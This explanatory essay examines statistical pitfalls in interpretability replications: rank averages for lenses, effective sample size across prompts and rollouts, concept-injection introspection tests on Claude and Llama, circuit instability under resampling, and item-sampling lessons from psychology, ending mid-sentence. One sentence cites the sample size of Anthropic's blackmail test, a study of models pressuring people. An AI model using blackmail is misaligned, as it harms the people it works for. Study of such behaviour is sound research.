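A usable question must be neither too hard nor too easy for the model. If the model can't answer without writing out its reasoning, there may be no intermediate to find, and if it has memorised the answer, it doesn't need one. Researchers usually keep only the questions a model gets right, which removes the ones that are too hard but leaves the memorised ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strong model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, 60 of them by way of the intermediate, and a weaker model answers 40, 10 of them that way. A perfect lens would find the intermediate on 67% of the strong model's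 correct answers and 25% of the weaker model's. The drop would come from the questions, but it would look as if the lens had failed or needed large models.

### What an average rank leaves out

Both replications had to condense many ranks into one number, and they chose very different ones. The GPT-2 author used the median. Nanda, Blank and Bhatia used the harmonic mean, which for ranks $r_1, \dots, r_n$ is

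$$H = \frac{n}{\sum_i 1/r_i}.$$

A target at rank 1 adds 1 to the sum in the denominator, while a target at rank 1,000 adds only 0.001, so the best ranks make up nearly all of the sum. The example below compares two invented lenses, each tested on five prompts.

| Ranks of the target | Harmonic mean | Geometric mean | Median | In the top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1000, 1000, 1000, 1000 | 5.0 | 251 | 1000 | 1 of 5 |
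| 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5.0 | 5 | 5 | 5 of 5 |

A lens that ranks the target first once and misses it completely four times has the same harmonic mean rank, $H$, as one that always ranks it fifth. In general, if a fraction $f$ of the targets rank first, $H$ is at most $1/f$, whatever the other ranks are. $H$ is also sensitive to small changes in the top ranks. If the target in the first row slipped from rank 1 to rank 2, $H$ would double to about 10, whereas halving all four of the bad ranks would leave it at about 5.

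The median has the opposite weakness. Suppose that on 60 prompts one lens ranks the target first 29 times and 10,000th the other 31 times, while a second lens ranks it 40th every time. Two researchers could publish opposite verdicts from these results, because the second lens has the better median rank (40 against 10,000) and the first has the better harmonic mean (2.1 against 40).

Either choice can be reasonable. The harmonic mean suits someone who wants to know how often a concept appears near the top and doesn't care whether a miss ranks 1,000th or 10,000th. The median is better for a claim about typical prompts. The geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the ranks, falls between the two. Publishing the ranks for all 60 prompts would take little space and let readers choose for themselves.

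On GPT-2 small, the choice could matter most at the early layers. Even with a median rank in the thousands there, the J-lens could have ranked the target first on a large minority of prompts, though there is no particular reason to expect that it did.

### One hundred rollouts from two prompts

The Qwen team also found that on ambiguous sentences, the J-lens list often contained Chinese tokens with meanings like "what does this mean", which Anthropic's study hadn't reported. They wondered whether these tokens reflected a process for identifying the kind of text the model was reading. To test this, they steered the model by subtracting the tokens' J-lens directions from its hidden states as it read the prompt.

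One prompt was "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat." Qwen normally recognised the pun, but when the team subtracted these tokens' directions, it praised the egg's nutritional value instead. The team chose that pair of replies by hand as an illustration. They then ran a more systematic test on puns, rhymes and requests marked as wordplay, with two prompts per category and 50 rollouts per prompt. A language model judged whether each coherent, on-topic reply recognised the context. Recognition fell more with the directions subtracted than under the control steering.

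That gives 100 rollouts per category, but they come from only two items. How many independent observations are they worth? Let $k$ be the number of prompts and $n$ the number of rollouts per prompt. The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the share of the total variance in outcomes that comes from differences between prompts. It is 0 if every prompt has the same recognition rate, and 1 if all the rollouts of a prompt always agree with each other while the prompts differ. If $\sigma^2$ is the total variance, the average over all rollouts has variance

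$$\frac{\text{ICC}\,\sigma^2}{k} + \frac{(1-\text{ICC})\,\sigma^2}{nk}.$$

More rollouts shrink the second term but not the first. Setting this equal to $\sigma^2/n_{\text{eff}}$, the variance of an average over $n_{\text{eff}}$ independent observations, gives the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{nk}{1 + (n-1)\,\text{ICC}}.$$

Here are the results for 100 rollouts arranged in different ways.

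| Prompts × rollouts | ICC = 0.1 | ICC = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 50 | 17 | 4 |
| 20 × 5 | 71 | 33 |
| 100 × 1 | 100 | 100 |

An ICC of 0.5 is what one would get if half of all prompts had a recognition rate of 15% and the other half a rate of 85%, which is not extreme. For an ICC of 0.1, the rates would be about 34% and 66%. Running more rollouts doesn't help much, because the effective sample size approaches $k/\text{ICC}$ as $n$ grows. At an ICC of 0.5, two prompts are worth at most 4 observations, and 50 rollouts of each already reach 3.9. By the same formula, the 180 rollouts from six prompts in Anthropic's blackmail test would be worth about 12 at that ICC.

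The steering test is somewhat better than these figures suggest, because the team ran each prompt both with and without steering. If one pun is easier to spot than the other, that difference cancels out in the comparison. The effect of steering can still vary from one prompt to another, so the relevant ICC is the one for that effect. That ICC may be lower, but two prompts are far too few to estimate it.

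The researchers picked the prompts by hand because the Chinese tokens were prominent there, and no formula corrects for that selection. The result is therefore about prompts where these tokens are unusually strong, though the researchers didn't select them for how they responded to steering. They also searched for the strongest steering that left the model coherent for each prompt and direction. Nanda calls the result preliminary and notes that it is always hard to rule out that steering merely damages the model.

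### Why the two verdicts are compatible

The J-lens ranked GPT-2's next word lower than the logit lens did. On Qwen, it found some unstated concepts, such as an English word behind a foreign-language prompt. Both results can be true of the same lens on the same model, and Anthropic reports that combination for Claude. The beginner's conclusion that the J-lens "does not work" on GPT-2 goes further than the measurements support, since neither GPT-2 test looked for an unstated concept.

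Even failing to find such concepts in GPT-2 would not have contradicted finding them in Qwen. The two models differ greatly in size and training, and Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether small models have a J-space.

Running one of the tests that succeeded on Qwen on GPT-2 small could show whether the two replications really disagree. GPT-2 small probably can't answer many two-step questions, but it has surely learned to handle common misspellings. A few hundred misspelled words, with the correct spelling as the target and a frequency list as a control, would test both lenses on content that GPT-2 plausibly represents. The author's code already contains everything needed to run this test.

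## Reports of injected concepts in Claude and Llama 3.1 405B

When a word ranks 12th, readers can see that it narrowly missed a top-10 cutoff. Some experiments record only success or failure, so they don't show near misses. One is the original injection test, which Lindsey (2025) introduced on Claude in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* and Gurnee and colleagues later adapted for J-lens directions. In 2026, an independent researcher tried the original test on Llama 3.1 405B, the largest open model in Meta's Llama family, and recorded no successes in 400 trials.

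### How the test works

To make a vector for "bread", Lindsey gave Claude the prompt "Tell me about bread", took the hidden state just before the answer, and subtracted the average hidden state for 100 other words. He then told Claude that he could inject "thoughts" into its network and would do so on half of the trials. He asked whether Claude detected an injected thought and, if so, what it was about. He added the vector, multiplied by a strength of 1, 2, 4 or 8, to the residual stream at one layer from just before the question until the end of the answer.

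A second model, Claude Sonnet 4, graded the answers. To count as a success, an answer had to be coherent, claim to notice a thought, name the right concept, and make the claim before mentioning the concept. Without the last rule, a model that the injection had pushed into writing about bread, for example, could guess from its own text that bread was the injected concept.

Lindsey used 50 randomly selected words and ran 50 trials for each combination of model, layer and strength, drawing a word at random each time. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, succeeding on about 20% of trials with injection at a layer about two thirds of the way through the model and a strength of 2. A strength of 4 worked about as well. At low strengths, Claude typically denied noticing anything, and at high strengths it rambled about the concept or produced garbled text. In 100 trials without injection, it never claimed to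 detect a thought.

Twenty per cent of 50 trials is ten successes, which gives a 95% Wilson interval of 11% to 33%. The true rate is probably somewhat below 20%, because Lindsey reports the result from the best of many layers and strengths.

### No successes in 400 trials

*Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tested two concepts, "love" and "all caps". It injected them at layer 84 of 126, two thirds of the way through the model, the same relative depth as on Claude. It used five injection strengths from 5 to 18, two versions of the prompt, and 20 trials for each combination, or 400 trials in all. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the answers by criteria modelled on Lindsey's. None of the 400 answers met all the criteria, and none of 80 trials without an injection produced a false claim.

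Two of the criteria conflicted. At low strengths, Llama wrote coherently but didn't mention the concept, while at high strengths it named the concept in the middle of nonsense, such as long runs of the word "caps". For "all caps", this change happened at a strength of about 11. Trying more strengths around that point, and also layers 70, 90 and 100, produced no successes.

The author rejects the idea that large models generally acquire this ability through post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The author suggests instead, with low confidence, that the ability comes from Anthropic's particular post-training at the scale of its largest models.

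### Two concepts, however many trials

If Llama had an independent 20% chance of success on each trial, the chance of no successes would be 0.8²⁰, or about 1%, in 20 trials and about 1 in 10³⁹ in 400. The null result looks decisive even if only one of the strengths suited Llama.

But the 400 trials came from only two concepts. Consider two ways in which a model could reach an overall rate of 20%:

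- It reports every concept on 20% of attempts.
- It reports 30% of concepts on two thirds of attempts, and the other 70% never.

Lindsey's headline figure can't distinguish these two cases, because he ran only about one trial per word at each setting. The difference matters a great deal for the Llama experiment. In the second case, 70% of concepts are undetectable, so two concepts drawn at random are both undetectable with probability 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%. Four hundred failures are then about as likely as tails on one coin toss, and another four thousand trials on the same two concepts would hardly change that probability.

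The table gives the chance that every concept tested is undetectable, for different shares of detectable concepts.

| Share of concepts the model can detect | 2 concepts | 10 concepts | 50 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 30% | 49% | 3% | under 0.1% |
| 50% | 25% | 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 80% | 4% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

So failing to detect two concepts is strong evidence only against the claim that a model can detect nearly every injected concept. Claude can't do that either, at least by Lindsey's test.

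Nine concepts with five trials each would have done much better. If the model can detect 30% of concepts, each on two thirds of attempts, the chance that all 45 trials fail is about 4%. Running those 45 trials at each of five strengths would take 225 trials, still far fewer than 400.

The calculation assumes that the concepts are a random sample. The post describes "love" and "all caps" as coming from Lindsey's set, but neither is among his 50 words. "All caps" is one of the examples he calls cherry-picked. He mentions "love" when describing a report that would *not* count as introspection, because it would merely reflect a tendency to say the word. If the concepts that work on Claude tend to work on other models too, "all caps" was a favourable choice, and its failure on Llama means more than the failure of a random concept would.

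### How much concepts differ

Lindsey had already found signs that some concepts are easier for models to report than others. Some went unreported at injection strengths that were enough for others, and Opus 4.1 did best on abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal".

Macar, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, measured the differences on Google's Gemma3-27B. (Lindsey is a coauthor, so this replication isn't fully independent.) They injected 500 concepts at layer 37 of 62 and calculated a detection rate for each. Any coherent claim to notice a thought counted as a detection, whether or not Gemma named the right concept. Gemma detected "Trees" on 97% of trials and "Monuments" on none. When the researchers split the concepts at a detection rate of 32%, the 242 above it averaged 66.1% and the 258 below it averaged 8.8%.

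Chance exaggerates this gap a little, because they sorted the concepts by the same rates that they averaged. But chance can't explain most of it, since a concept's vector alone predicted 44% of the variation in detection rates.

The gap between the two groups accounts for about 35% of the variance in individual outcomes. The concept is the item here, so at an intraclass correlation of 0.35, two concepts provide less information than six independent observations.

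Gemma is less extreme than the 30% example, though. Even a concept with the lower group's average detection rate of 8.8% would be detected at least once in 20 trials 84% of the time. For a model like Gemma, the chance of two concepts both going undetected would be below 49%. Lindsey's criteria also require the model to name the concept correctly, which makes failures more common.

### The same Llama with 821 concepts

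In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) ran the test on the same Llama model and on Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. They used Lindsey's 50 words and 771 others. On Llama, they tried eight layers and, in the main analysis, four strengths, for a total of 26,272 trials.

| Model | Concepts | Claimed to detect a thought | Also named the right concept | False positives |
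|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 50 | not given as a number | about 20% | 0 of 100 |
| Gemma3-27B | 500 | 39% | not given as a number | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 821 | up to 53.9% | up to 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 821 | up to 31.7% | up to 12.9% | 0 of 50 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (LessWrong) | 2 | not given as a number | 0 of 400 | 0 of 80 |

The rates aren't strictly comparable. Lederman and Mahowald left incoherent answers out of the denominator, while Lindsey counted them as failures. Lederman and Mahowald also told the grading model to be very lenient, so that "weather" would count as correct for "lightning". Lindsey's standard would give lower rates on the same answers. Still, their result rules out the strongest reading of the LessWrong post, that Llama can't report injected concepts at all.

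The meaning of these reports is less certain. At many layers, a model under injection was about as likely to claim that *another* model had received a thought, although it had no evidence about the other model. Injection may therefore have made the models say yes to questions of this kind. Lederman and Mahowald looked for layers where this didn't happen and focused their further checks there, mostly on Qwen. At one of its better settings, Qwen claimed on 29% of trials to feel that it had hands, and on about 16% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Both rates were lower than its detection rate at those layers, so a tendency to say yes doesn't explain all of the effect. There is less evidence that Llama's reports reflect real detection.

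### Why the two Llama results differ

The choice of layer could explain the difference even if the choice of concepts had no effect. In Lederman and Mahowald's experiment, Llama detected and correctly named the concept on 12.9% of coherent trials at layer 30, 8.1% at layer 40 and 0.7% at layer 80. The LessWrong author used layer 84 and checked layers 70, 90 and 100. At a success rate of 0.7%, 400 independent trials would produce 2.8 successes on average, and none 6% of the time. The stricter scoring makes zero successes even more likely.

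Llama's best layer was about a quarter of the way through the model. Two thirds of the way through was a sensible first guess, because Claude did best there.

The same experiment is less informative about strength. The two studies may have scaled their vectors differently, so a strength of 10 in one may not equal 10 in the other. The LessWrong author searched strengths quite finely for two concepts at late layers, so the search is unlikely to have missed a strength that works there, but it provides no evidence about layer 30.

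Numerical precision is another possible cause. The author stored Llama's weights in an 8-bit format to fit the model onto rented hardware, and acknowledges that this might have disrupted the hidden states. Running the same concepts at layer 30 in both the 8-bit and original formats would test this. If Llama succeeds equally often in both, precision isn't the cause.

The wording of the prompt can matter even more than these settings. Macar and colleagues cite an experiment by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues in which a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9% when the prompt included accurate information about how introspection might work. At 0.3%, a study with 400 independent trials would have a 30% chance of finding no detections, and its author might reasonably conclude that the model lacked the ability.

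The remaining explanation, which the LessWrong author favours, is Anthropic's post-training. Post-training does seem to matter. Macar and colleagues tested successive training stages of the open model OLMo-3.1-32B. The early versions claimed to detect thoughts whether or not any had been injected, and a clear difference appeared only after the model had learned from pairs of better and worse answers. In Gemma, removing a direction associated with refusing requests raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, with 7.3% false positives. But neither model comes from Anthropic, so several kinds of post-training can produce the ability. Showing that Claude's post-training is special would require testing Claude and Llama on the same words with the same grader, each at its own best layer and injection strength.

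A commenter on the post raised a different explanation, based on other open models. It attributes apparent introspection to changes in the model's uncertainty and to information leaking through the context. The author liked the idea but pointed out that the study behind it included no Anthropic model, and that only Anthropic could run the decisive test on Claude.

### Near misses and lucky guesses

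An injection can make "yes" more likely in the middle layers even when the model answers "no". Lederman and Mahowald used the logit lens to compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no" on trials where the model coherently denied noticing anything. In the middle layers, the ratio of "yes" to "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times as high as without an injection, but later layers lowered it again. When they injected concepts before unrelated questions whose correct answer was no, the ratio usually fell, so a general push towards "yes" doesn't explain the rise. The same measurement on the LessWrong author's trials could show whether the injection had this effect in Llama when it answered "no".

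Testing only two concepts could also have produced a misleading success. When Qwen claimed to detect a thought but named the wrong one, it said "apple" 75% of the time. Llama's most common wrong guess was also "apple", at 21%. The lenient grading rules accept anything closely related to the injected concept, so "apple" would presumably have counted as correct for the listed concepts "fruit", "lemon", "banana" and "cherry". A researcher who tested Qwen on only "lemon" and "banana" might have reported that it identifies injected concepts most of the time. Across 821 concepts, a few such lucky guesses barely affect the average.

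## Circuits that change when the data are resampled

Cutoffs cause similar trouble in circuit research, which tries to find the parts of a model that do a particular job. These parts are attention heads and feed-forward blocks (which process one token position at a time), and they pass information to later parts through the residual stream. Researchers call each link a connection, or edge, and GPT-2 small has 32,491 of them.

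A circuit is a subset of a model's connections that researchers claim carries out a task. Common methods score every connection and keep those above a cutoff. A connection that scores close to the cutoff can therefore enter or leave the circuit when the scores shift a little.

### How edge attribution patching scores a connection

A model should prefer singular verbs after "The book on the table" and plural verbs after "The books on the table". In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) measure this behaviour as the total probability of singular verbs minus that of plural verbs.

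The direct way to score a connection is activation patching, which means running the model on the "book" prompt but giving that one connection the value it had on the "books" prompt. If the measure falls sharply, the connection matters for agreement. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) explains that this takes a lot of computation because every connection needs its own run on every prompt. With 1,000 prompts, GPT-2 small would need about 32 million runs.

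Edge attribution patching (EAP), which *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) introduced, estimates all the scores from three passes through the model per pair of prompts:

- Run both prompts and record the value each connection carries, $a$ on the first prompt and $a'$ on the second.
- Work backwards from the measure $M$ to find its gradient at every connection, which is how much $M$ would change per unit of change in the value there.
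- Multiply the gradient by the difference between the two values:

$$\text{score} = (a' - a) \cdot \frac{\partial M}{\partial a}$$

Then average each connection's scores over all the prompts, sort the connections by the absolute size of the average, and keep the top $k$.

The multiplication assumes that $M$ changes in a straight line, and the score can be badly wrong when it doesn't. Suppose $M$ equals the connection's value up to 1 and stays at 1 above that, and the connection carries 3 on the first prompt and 0 on the second. Patching would lower $M$ from 1 to 0, so the true effect is −1. But the curve is flat at 3, so the gradient is zero and EAP gives the connection a score of 0.

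The integrated-gradients variant, EAP-IG, averages the gradient at several points between the two prompts. These points exist because prompts are lists of numbers inside the model and can be blended. On the way from 3 to 0, the gradient is 0 for two thirds of the distance and 1 for the rest, so the average is 1/3 and the score is −3 × 1/3 = −1, which is correct. A variant that needs less computation averages only the gradients at the two ends, which are 0 and 1, and gets −1.5. Three reasonable methods therefore give one connection three different scores, 0, −1 and −1.5. In real models EAP-IG is also only an estimate, because it assumes that the value on a connection changes at a constant rate as the input changes.

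### Two connections change places

In a hypothetical example, a researcher scores a model's ten connections on one set of prompts and then on another set of the same kind, keeping the top five each time.

| Connection | Score on the first set | Score on the second set |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| B | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| C | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| D | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| E | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| F | 0.32 | 0.34 |
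| G | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| H | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| I | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| J | 0.03 | 0.04 |

No score moved by more than 0.03, but F has replaced E in the circuit. Researchers usually measure the similarity of two circuits by their Jaccard overlap, which is the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in either:

$$J = \frac{|C_1 \cap C_2|}{|C_1 \cup C_2|} = \frac{4}{6} \approx 0.67$$

If two circuits are the same size and differ in a fraction $f$ of their connections, their overlap is $(1-f)/(1+f)$. Circuits that have 80% of their connections in common therefore have an overlap of about 0.67, which is lower than one might expect. An overlap of 0.80 means that about 11% of each circuit differs, and an overlap of 0.33 means that half of it does.

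### Three kinds of new data

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how often this happens on real models. They first posted the paper in October 2025. It covers GPT-2 small, Meta's Llama-3.2-1B and the instruction-tuned version of that Llama, on three tasks:

- Indirect object identification: completing a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".
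- Subject-verb agreement, as in the "book" example.
- Greater-than: completing a span of years with a later year than the one it starts from.

They first ran exact patching on every connection in GPT-2 small. Across prompts, the standard deviation of a typical connection's score was about half its mean. With EAP, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

We can use these figures to estimate how many prompts it would take to rank E and F reliably. Suppose their true average scores are 0.33 and 0.32, each score's standard deviation across prompts equals its average, and the two scores vary independently. With 100 prompts, F would have the higher average 41% of the time. Reducing that to 5% would take about 5,700 prompts, or about 1,400 with the smaller spread of exact patching.

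Méloux and colleagues then ran the whole procedure, with EAP-IG, on three kinds of new data. For the bootstrap test, they made 100 datasets by drawing prompts at random from the original dataset with replacement, so some prompts appear several times and others not at all. This approximates collecting a different sample of the same size. For the other two tests, they used newly generated datasets and paraphrased prompts, leaving subject-verb agreement out of the paraphrase test because its prompts are so simple.

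They also measured circuit error, the share of prompts on which the circuit gives a different answer from the full model when every connection outside the circuit is set to its corrupted value. These are the average overlaps and errors for each combination of model and task in their table.

| Task and model | Overlap: bootstrap | Overlap: new data | Overlap: paraphrase | Error: bootstrap | Error: new data | Error: paraphrase |
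|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than, Llama | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Greater-than, Llama-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Indirect object, Llama | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Indirect object, Llama-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Indirect object, GPT-2 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Agreement, Llama | 0.66 | 0.80 | – | 0.80 | 0.77 | – |
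| Agreement, Llama-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | – | 0.75 | 0.74 | – |
| Agreement, GPT-2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | – | 0.08 | 0.06 | – |
| Average | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.15 |

The bootstrap average of 0.56 means that two resamples of the same data typically produce circuits that differ in more than a quarter of their connections. GPT-2's perfect overlap on agreement raises this average, but that circuit has only one connection. Without that case, the average is 0.50. For Llama on indirect objects, the overlap varies widely between pairs of circuits, with a mean of 0.39 and a standard deviation of 0.33. That circuit has only about seven connections with the default settings, so swapping even one changes the overlap substantially.

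The averages in the last row aren't directly comparable because the paraphrase column leaves out agreement, the task with the highest errors on Llama. On the five combinations that all three tests share, the average overlaps are 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80, and the average errors are 0.38, 0.16 and 0.15.

Méloux and colleagues conclude from the bootstrap errors that resampling produces circuits that are less faithful to the model. Their other results make this doubtful, because the error was about as high without resampling. For Llama on indirect objects, the circuit found on fixed data has an error of 0.65, and the bootstrap average is 0.66. The figures for the other combinations of model and task are just as close.

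New datasets gave steadier circuits than resamples did, which is also surprising, because a fresh sample of the same size should vary about as much as a bootstrap sample. The researchers suggest that the general mechanism is robust to changes in the prompts even though individual connections fluctuate. Another possibility is that the new datasets were larger or more uniform. For Llama on indirect objects, the error fell from 0.66 to 0.15 with the new data, so the two sets of prompts must differ in some important way.

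### Which settings matter most

Méloux and colleagues held the data fixed and compared up to eight configurations of the method on each model and task. They measured how much each circuit overlapped with a "median" circuit that represents the group.

The scoring formula had the most consistent effect. One version of EAP-IG blends the inputs, as described above, and another blends the values inside the model. Circuits from the second version overlapped with the median circuit by 0.10, 0.13 and 0.53 on the three tasks for Llama-Instruct, and by 0.04 and 0 on the two tasks reported for GPT-2.

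How scores were combined across prompts had a large effect in some cases and none in others. Taking the median score instead of the sum reduced the overlap with the median circuit from 0.57 to 0.09 for Llama-Instruct on the greater-than task, but left all 20 connections in place for GPT-2 on the indirect-object task.

Some of the lowest overlaps are misleading, though. On indirect objects, one configuration produced a 448-connection circuit for Llama. Its overlap with the seven-connection median circuit is 0.016, or 7/448, which is the highest possible for circuits of those sizes, so the large circuit contains every connection in the small one.

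The circuit also depends on the corrupted prompt. In another test on GPT-2, the researchers corrupted the prompt by adding random noise, and the circuits changed with the amount of noise. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proposes finding circuits without corrupted prompts. Its method ranks parts of the model by what the gradients for many paraphrases have in common.

When Méloux and colleagues varied many settings at once for GPT-2 on the greater-than task, they obtained 330 circuits. Only 464 of the 32,491 connections appeared in any of them, so the selection isn't random. The most common connection was in 92% of the circuits, but the fiftieth most common was in only 49%.

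They recommend that anyone who publishes a circuit also publish its average overlap and the variation in its error over at least 100 bootstrap resamples. They tentatively suggest an overlap of 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. In their bootstrap test, only the single-connection circuit reaches 0.8. They also ask researchers to justify their settings, show how the circuit changes under other settings, and vary the strength of the corruption.

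A better formula can make circuits change less when the data are resampled. Wu and colleagues replaced the constant-rate assumption in EAP-IG with the actual change in each connection's value at every step. Their circuits from four sets of 1,000 prompts overlapped more than EAP-IG's did, or about as much.

### Could different circuits do the same job?

A defender of circuits could argue that these numbers don't matter, because if a model has several routes to the same answer, two circuits may contain different connections and still support the same explanation. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) formalizes this idea, and in its account an interpretation doesn't determine a unique circuit. The reverse problem is that several explanations can fit the same network. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) tested 56 logical formulas as accounts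 of how a tiny network computes "one or the other but not both", and four of them fitted.

Among the results of Méloux and colleagues, those for the greater-than task best support the reply. For the two Llama models, the connections in the bootstrap circuits change between resamples, with overlaps of only 0.42 and 0.33, but the circuits' errors stay close to 0.21, with a standard deviation of about 0.02.

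But circuits with equal error rates can disagree on individual prompts, just as lenses with the same average score can. Two circuits with error rates of 21% could give different answers on as many as 42% of prompts.

The reply fails for Llama on agreement, and on indirect objects with the original data. The circuits there differ from the model on 66% to 80% of prompts, so they can't be different ways of doing the model's job. For Llama-Instruct on indirect objects, circuits of 3, 6, 7, 9 and 12 connections from five configurations all have an error of 0.69. Perhaps any circuit with so few connections would have this error, because nearly the whole model is running on corrupted values. The same explanation may apply to greater-than, where five different circuits from Llama-Instruct all have an error of 0.20. Measuring the error of an empty circuit, and of random circuits of the same size,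 would settle this.

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran a much better test of the reply. In their copying task, the model sees five words, a target word, ten other words and then the same five words again, and must produce the target. They extracted 75 circuits from five models from Pythia, a family of open models for research, using words of different frequencies. Their main method, ACDC, tests connections one at a time and removes each one if doing so changes the model's output by less than a threshold.

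On the largest model, only 21% to 27% of connections recurred in all three extractions from words of the same frequency. Yet across the five models, a circuit from one extraction was on average 99% to 102% as accurate on another extraction's test prompts as on its own. Every circuit beat 100 random circuits of the same size. On the four larger models, the connections that appeared for at least three of the five kinds of word data alone recovered nearly all of the accuracy.

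The unstable connections were also the ones near the cutoff. Bayat Makou and colleagues ranked all connections by EAP-IG score and compared the ranks with the number of connections in the circuit. Connections selected for all five kinds of word data had a median rank of 0.39 to 0.50 times that number, well inside the cutoff. Connections selected for only one kind had a median rank of 1.1 to 3.3 times that number, outside the cutoff.

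To check that the test does not always find circuits interchangeable, the researchers also trained small models to copy from the prompt when given one cue and to use a memorised table when given another. Circuits for the same cue had an overlap of 0.79 and were interchangeable, while circuits for different cues had an overlap of 0.21, and the connections specific to one cue did not help with the other.

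This is good evidence, at least for copying, that an explanation can be stable even when the circuit's membership is not, and a smaller test on subject-verb agreement also supported this. But it doesn't show that the Llama circuits are good explanations. When Bayat Makou and colleagues used EAP-IG to find circuits the same size as ACDC's, these gave the right answer on only 2% to 15% of prompts on the four larger models, compared with 88% to 96% for ACDC's. The EAP-IG circuits needed up to five times as many connections to reach half the model's accuracy.

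Circuits may also differ because the model actually uses different routes for different prompts. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 agreement prompts on GPT-2 small. The sentence templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but almost not at all between groups. In one case, they used one prompt's circuit to push the model towards plural verbs on another prompt, but the model moved towards singular verbs. The paraphrase test by Méloux and colleagues could not have detected this split because it left out agreement.

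Even with exhaustive testing, the size of a circuit can depend on the cutoff. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested every subset of 14 influential attention heads in six GPT-2 models on an indirect-object task. They looked for the smallest set of heads whose values, when copied from another prompt, changed the output to match that prompt more than 95% of the time. Some models needed two heads and others needed three, although the models differed only in their training seed and all were at least 98.9% accurate on the task. In one model, the number rose from two to three and fell back to two during the second half of training, while accuracy stayed the same.

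## How to spread a replication over items, models and seeds

Psychologists have faced a similar problem to the single-prompt one. In 1973, Herbert Clark criticised researchers who tested many people on a few words and then drew conclusions about language in general. Suppose that 50 people read 20 nouns and 20 verbs aloud, and they read the nouns faster. If those nouns happen to be more familiar than those verbs, another 50 people will read them faster too, and the result will seem to confirm a general difference between nouns and verbs that may not exist. Clark called this the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy, because the analysis treats the 40 words as if they were the whole language.

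The usual test, called F1, averages each person's times over the words, so it allows for the choice of people but not for the choice of words. F2 averages each word's times over the people, so it allows only for the choice of words. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated such experiments and found that in extreme cases the false-positive rates of F1 and F2 were at least ten times the intended rate, which means at least 50% for a test set at 5%. Clark's remedy, min F′, combines the two tests and allows for both choices. An example in seminar slides by Schuurman (2011) is significant by F1 and nearly so by F2, but has p = 0.195 by min F′.

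In a lens experiment, prompts correspond to words and models to people. Running one prompt on a dozen models is like testing a dozen people on a single word, which repeats the mistake Clark described.

Raaijmakers (1999) writes in *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"* that Clark's critique changed how psychologists analysed such data for the next 20 years, but not always for good reasons. Schuurman summarises the later argument, which is that the bias arises because different conditions contain different items, so matching the items or rotating them through the conditions greatly reduces it. The researcher in the spider example did this by asking the same question under both instructions. She would still need many questions, because an instruction that helps with questions about spiders may not help with questions about planets.

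### What should carry over to other models

Before choosing models, a researcher has to decide what would count as the same result in another model. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, suggests five ways in which parts of two models can correspond:

- function: they do the same job;
- position: they sit at the same layer, or at the same relative depth;
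- development: they appear at the same point in training;
- relation: they connect to other parts in the same way;
- configuration: they occupy similar regions of the space of weights or hidden states.

A finding can replicate in one respect and not in another. Trott looked for attention heads that attend to the immediately preceding token, using nine training seeds of each of four small Pythia models. These heads appeared at about the same time in every model, after roughly 1,000 training steps or 2 billion tokens. Their location was much less consistent. In the smallest model, they tended to form in layer 3 with some seeds and in layer 4 with others, despite the same design and data. The study measured only where the heads attend, so it doesn't show that they have the same function in each model.

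In lens experiments, an effect may therefore appear at different layers in different models. The claim that a model ranks the unstated animal highly before it answers is about function. Specifying that this happens two thirds of the way through the model adds a claim about position. The first Llama injection test relied on the assumption that the best depth on Claude would carry over, and it probably failed partly for that reason.

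Most models come with only one training seed, which makes this hard to study properly. Trott adds that the available models reflect commercial and research interests and aren't a representative sample of possible models. Researchers can still use families with published seeds or training checkpoints, such as Pythia and OLMo 2, and a study of position needs no checkpoints.

### The variance of an average effect

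Suppose a researcher measures the difference between two conditions on $n_i$ items in each of $n_m$ models, with $n_s$ seeds for each item in each model. If she draws the items and models at random, the variance of the average effect is

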